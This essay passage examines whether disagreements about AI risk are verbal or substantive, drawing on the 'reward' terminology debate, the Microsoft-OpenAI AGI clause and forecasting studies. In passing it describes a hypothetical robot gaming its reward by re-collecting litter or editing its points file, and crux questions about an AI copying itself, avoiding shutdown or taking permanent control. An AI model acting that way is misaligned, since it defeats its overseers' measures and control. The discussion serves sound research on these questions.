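A technical word can also mislead the people who use it. In reinforcement learning, "reward" is a number that the training program calculates from what a system does and uses to decide how strongly to adjust the system's weights. Alex Turner, who commented on Belrose and Pope's essay, thinks "reward" is about the worst possible name for it. People normally want rewards, so the name makes it seem obvious that a trained system will want this one.

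Suppose a cleaning robot's training program gives it a point for every piece of litter it puts in the bin. Training strengthens whatever the robot did before each point. The trained robot might look for litter without representing the points, or it might pursue the points and tip litter out of the bin to collect the same pieces again. The points are usually called "reward" in both cases, but only the second robot is seeking them. Turner is right that we can't infer the second case from how the training program uses the points. He says he lost thousands of hours of research to the mistaken idea that such systems maximise reward, although the idea may have misled him more than the word did.

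A defender of the older worry can accept all this and reply that we can't learn which robot we have from a better name. We can still ask, without using the word "reward", whether training with a number tends to produce systems that try to increase it. A system that tried to increase the number would often do well in training, so training might produce one. Turner mentions what he considers the strongest argument for this, which is that human brains seem to learn partly by reinforcement, and people often care about something close to the signal that trains them.

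This question is substantive, and experiments could help answer it. Researchers could give the trained robot access to the file that stores its points and see whether it changes the total or goes on collecting litter. Changing the name may still be worthwhile, because a misleading name can affect which experiments people think of.

### The AGI clause

For several years, a lot of money depended on the meaning of "artificial general intelligence", or AGI. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI.

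OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition would be hard to apply in a contract. For example, it's unclear whether a system is highly autonomous if a person has to check its work once a day. According to press reports that Willison cites, the test in a 2023 agreement was instead whether OpenAI had systems that could earn its early investors their maximum profit, about $100 billion.

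A system could meet one of these definitions without meeting the other. Suppose a system outperformed people at most kinds of work, but competitors sold similar systems so cheaply that OpenAI could never make $100 billion from it. It would be AGI under the Charter but not under the reported agreement. A system that only wrote software might earn $100 billion without being AGI under the Charter.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and the companies' revenue-sharing agreement would last until the panel verified it. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until verification or through 2030, whichever came first. Two panel members could have agreed about everything a system did and still disagreed about whether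 it was AGI. Their dispute would have been verbal, but they couldn't have resolved it by banning the word, because the contract required them to apply it.

The companies said in February 2026 that the definition and the process hadn't changed, but they replaced the terms two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that it would have a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison inferred that the clause had been removed, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reported the same.

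The word may also have mattered briefly in another deal. A February 2026 press report in CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* said that $35 billion of Amazon's planned investment would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or moving to sell shares to the public. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. Lee (2026), in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion*, reported that Amazon had paid the full $50 billion by August.

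OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and ended a press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* notes that OpenAI didn't formally claim this in its launch materials. When a journalist asked whether the company was formally declaring AGI, Brockman answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an account quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

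A few months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have required a decision from the panel. Under the April terms, whether Astra is AGI does not affect what OpenAI owes Microsoft. The word may still influence customers and investors, much as calling an interrogation "torture" affects how people view it. Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term.

### What would change if the other side had the word?

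One test of whether a word is worth arguing over is whether conceding it to the other side would change anyone's decisions. Nobody would act differently if one side of the campers' dispute conceded the meaning of "going round", but Microsoft would have lost exclusive rights if the panel had agreed in late 2025 to call some system AGI.

When a decision depends on a word only because a rule contains it, the people who control the rule can usually replace the word with a description of what they want. The village show could print "no packet mixes" on its entry form. Judges and auditors often can't change the rules they apply, so they may have to argue about the meaning. When a decision depends on the impression the word gives, a plain description is often better. A company could say that it trained its model on people's ratings and let its customers decide how reassuring that is.

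Sometimes no decision depends on what a word means, and the parties can stop arguing about it. They should still check whether they disagree about anything else. Even if Turner's opponents stopped using the word "reward", someone would still have to find out whether the robot was seeking litter or points.

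## How much disagreement about AI risk is verbal?

The disputes over counting arguments, value specification and reward each involved only a few people, so we can't infer from them how common verbal disputes are, and nobody seems to have counted. But studies of larger groups give some evidence about how often people mean different things by the same word, and how much disagreement remains when everyone answers the same carefully worded question.

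### One word, several concepts

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) asked 1,799 Americans about either ten common animals or ten US politicians. Each participant compared one of the ten with pairs of the others. Someone assigned "finch", for example, had to say whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants answered 36 such questions twice each, and also guessed how many people in 100 would agree with them.

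People repeated their own answers 88% of the time, so they weren't guessing. Marti and colleagues then used a statistical model to sort people into groups that answered alike. The model allows for some random answers and adds a group only if that fits the answers much better. With up to 100 people per word, the researchers found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. They estimated how many groups they had missed using a method ecologists use to estimate the number of unseen species, and concluded that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions such as "Is a finch smart?", gave similar results.

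Participants were mostly unaware of these differences. Unless a large majority agreed with them, they typically guessed that about two thirds of people did, even when almost nobody shared their answer.

Not all of these variants are different meanings in the sense that matters for verbal disputes. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale, perhaps because one is thinking of feathers and the other of swimming, and still pick out exactly the same birds as penguins. The finding that people overestimate how far others agree with them is more relevant, because people who assume agreement have little reason to ask what anybody means. Defining technical terms should reduce the variation, but researchers have to notice that a definition is needed.

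### Judgements and representations

*Dimensions of Disagreement* (Oktar, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes differences in what people judge to be true from differences in how they represent the subject. It measures the difference in judgement by subtracting one person's probability from the other's. If Galileo gave a probability of 0.9 to the sun being at the centre of the universe and Pope Urban VIII gave it 0.1, they differed by 0.8.

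People can make the same judgements about a subject but represent it differently. Early astronomers disagreed about whether the sun or the earth was at the centre, but they made similar predictions about where the planets would appear. The same evidence can also make both sides more confident. For example, the stars look the same size all year. Believers in a central earth expected this because they thought the stars' distance from the earth never changed, while believers in a central sun explained it by saying the stars were enormously far away.

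Oktar and colleagues propose measuring differences in representation by asking people how similar various items are and comparing the patterns in their answers. For example, Mira, Joel and Ruth might rate how similar three chatbot faults are to one another on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair of faults | Mira | Joel | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing a source, flattering a user | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Inventing a source, hiding its aims | 2 | 2 | 3 |
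| Flattering a user, hiding its aims | 2 | 8 | 3 |

Ruth's ratings are all one point higher than Mira's, so the correlation between them is 1. The correlation between Mira's ratings and Joel's is −0.5. Mira groups flattery with invented sources, perhaps because she sees both as ordinary faults, while Joel groups it with hidden aims, perhaps because he sees both as deceit.

If Mira and Joel argue about whether a flattering chatbot is "deceptive", these ratings are a reason to check what each means by the word. They don't show that the argument is verbal, because Mira and Joel may disagree about whether flattery and hidden aims have the same cause inside a model, which is a substantive question. Similarly, the astronomers could have meant the same thing by "the sun" while disagreeing about where it was.

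### Two months on one question

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a study in which the Forecasting Research Institute fixed the question first and then looked at how much disagreement remained. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 22 people with very different views of the danger from AI. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, and the other two were domain experts. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew about AI, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study.

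The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material, argued on a private forum, and had a call with a member of the other group every two weeks.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse, beginning before 2100, that kept the world's yearly output below $1 trillion or its population below one million for at least a million years. Participants also forecast other outcomes.

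| Outcome | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first forecast) | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same (final forecast) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI more seriously, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

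Fixing the definition of "existential" achieves part of what the method of elimination does, because nobody in the study could then have been arguing about how bad an event must be to count. If the gap had come entirely from that word, it should have closed, but most of it remained.

The question about 60% of people dying tests another possible explanation, that the sceptics merely expected a few people to survive. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups' forecasts were closer on this question but still far apart. They were closer as a ratio, since the concerned group's median was about 170 times the sceptics' for existential catastrophe and 32 times for 60% deaths. But the difference between the medians grew from about 20 percentage points to 31.

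The concerned group and the sceptics disagree much less about the risk over the next thousand years if we also count outcomes such as a halving of the population or very low well-being. Both groups thought that AI would very probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. They differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with medians of 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the sceptics. So a dispute over whether AI is "a serious threat to humanity" may be partly verbal, because one person may mean this century and the other any time in the future.

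The phrase "high risk" can also lead to verbal disagreement. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Someone who calls a 1% risk low could agree with this sceptic about the probability and disagree only about the label, or about how much society should do to avoid the risk.

### Which sub-questions explained the gap?

Participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes, here meaning questions whose answers would change people's estimates. They looked mainly for questions that events would settle by 2030, and made forecasts on 33 of them. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7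 percentage points to about 21.5.

The sceptics' low estimates partly explain why no single question did better. Someone who now puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put it above 1%. If they did, their expected future estimate would exceed 0.1%, so their present estimate should already be higher.

Most of the gap between the groups came from their longer-term expectations. They disagreed about how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These are substantive questions, although nobody can answer them yet.

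The groups also differed over what counts as good evidence. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group gave such arguments more weight and pointed out that many large animals had died out after humans arrived. The sceptics said that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group said that survival would require many things to go right.

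### What a fixed definition leaves open

A precise definition can still leave out what people are worried about. In the study, an AI taking permanent control wouldn't count as an existential catastrophe if it left a billion people alive in a working economy. One concerned participant's estimate fell because they had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that didn't meet the definition, so the fall is little evidence that they had become less worried.

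Even when people define the outcome precisely, they can still use the words in their arguments about it differently. A concerned participant said one of the sceptics' best points was that the case for AI risk relies on vague concepts like "intelligence". Two participants could have meant different things by that word throughout the eight weeks, even though they agreed on what "extinction" meant.

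People could also interpret the sub-questions differently. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of whether an AI will resist being shut down. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous may imagine a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that only technically meets the criteria. If so, each is saying what they would conclude from a different event.

Even the probabilities people give may not be comparable. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* describes a die with a star on one side and possibly on three others. Of two people who know the same things about the die, one might reasonably answer 1/6 when asked how confident they are that a star will come up, and the other might answer 4/6 when asked whether a star could come up. Experienced forecasters probably mean much the same thing by "20%", but defining extinction carefully doesn't guarantee that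 everyone does.

The study also can't tell us how much AI researchers disagree in general, since the institute chose the participants for their opposing views.

### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The institute has since begun surveying a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes forecasts by 339 experts on questions such as how much of America's electricity AI will use in 2030. About half of the variance in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts, and the rest comes from each expert's own uncertainty.

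Suppose one expert thinks that AI's share of electricity use will be 4% or 8%, with even odds, and another thinks that it will be 8% or 12%, also with even odds. Their average forecasts are 6% and 10%. The variance between those averages is 4, and the variance within each expert's forecast is also 4, so the total is 8. If one expert completely persuaded the other, half of the variance would remain. There isn't much room for a verbal dispute about electricity, so the disagreement is probably mostly substantive.

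Other questions are easier to misread, such as those framed as predictions about other people's judgements. The institute revised *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel's first results, after readers found an error involving a question of this kind. A prediction about people's judgements can differ greatly from a prediction about the event itself. If everyone in a room gives rain a 40% chance, nobody thinks rain is more likely than not, so the right forecast of how many people expect rain is zero.

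The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave of questions, which covered the arrival of AGI and repeated a question from the first wave in 2025. Repeating a question helps to separate a change in what people expect from a change in what they were asked, though panellists may have come to understand a word in the question differently since they first answered it.

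The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave, in which participants were asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, and separately about one "directly caused by AI". Participants could disagree about whether "directly" covers a case where a person uses an AI system to design a virus and then releases it. Anyone comparing estimates of "AI risk" should also check the threshold, since the death of 10% of the population, the death of 60% and extinction are very different outcomes.

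### Restating, cruxes and bets

Alignment researchers use several methods to find out what they disagree about. One is to restate the other side's view until its holders accept the summary. A stricter version is the ideological Turing test, in which someone argues for a view they reject and judges try to distinguish that person from a real believer.

In the 2023 project, participants summarised each other's views during their calls, and a final survey asked them for the best arguments on each side. Their summaries closely matched what the other side said, so simple misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But the researchers judged the match themselves. They didn't ask participants whether the other group had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. Someone could also repeat "alignment is a hard problem" perfectly while meaning something else by "alignment".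 The exercise would be a better test for verbal disputes if participants had to restate a view without its key terms.

In another practice, called double crux, the two sides look for a claim they disagree about that would change either side's mind on the main question if that side turned out to be wrong about it. The 2023 project was an unusually thorough search for something similar, and it mostly found that the two groups had different cruxes. The concerned group's most informative questions tended to be about alignment research, and the sceptics' about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI systems seeking power. Both groups would also have learned a lot from finding out whether their own peers would change their minds. Double crux may still work well on smaller questions that people can investigate now.

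Scientists who have run joint studies with their opponents provide more encouraging evidence. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey in which about 34% of them described some change of belief, 24% described none, and about 41% said that it was complicated. One said the work had shown when each side's intuition holds, which is useful even if nobody changes sides. However, these are self-reports, and the survey doesn't show how many would have changed their minds anyway. The scientists could also run experiments together, which isn't possible for disagreements about the year 2100.

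People who bet must agree on an outcome and on who will judge it. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. Someone who puts the probability at 20% should be willing to pay up to £20 for it, and someone who puts it at 0.12% should be glad to sell it for more than 12p. But nobody could collect the winnings after human extinction, so people have to bet on earlier events.

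Those bets may not tell us who is right about catastrophe. According to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute's analysis of an earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, and both groups underestimated AI progress. Bets between the two groups on those questions would have given neither much reason to trust the other's view of 2100.

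### Separate literatures

Researchers on AI ethics and AI safety mostly cite their own communities, but this doesn't show that the two fields contradict each other. Dentists and heart surgeons probably don't cite each other much either, because they study different things. Citations between fields can even be a sign of disagreement, since people often cite a paper to attack it. To find a conflict, we need a claim that researchers in one field assert and researchers in the other deny in the same sense.

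Jha and colleagues describe concerns that are compatible, though they look opposed. Some researchers worry that predictive policing software does harm because it has learned shallow or biased patterns and is bad at its task. Others worry that future systems will be dangerous because they are so capable. Both groups could be right, even about two products from the same company. They might still compete for funding, and citation counts wouldn't show whether they disagree about any fact.

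Separate research communities are more likely to start using the same words differently, because nobody objects when the meanings change. The term "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 in research on highly capable future systems, and other researchers later adopted it for different purposes. Someone could test whether two fields really disagree by replacing words like "alignment" in each field's claims with plain descriptions, then asking researchers in the other field which claims they reject.
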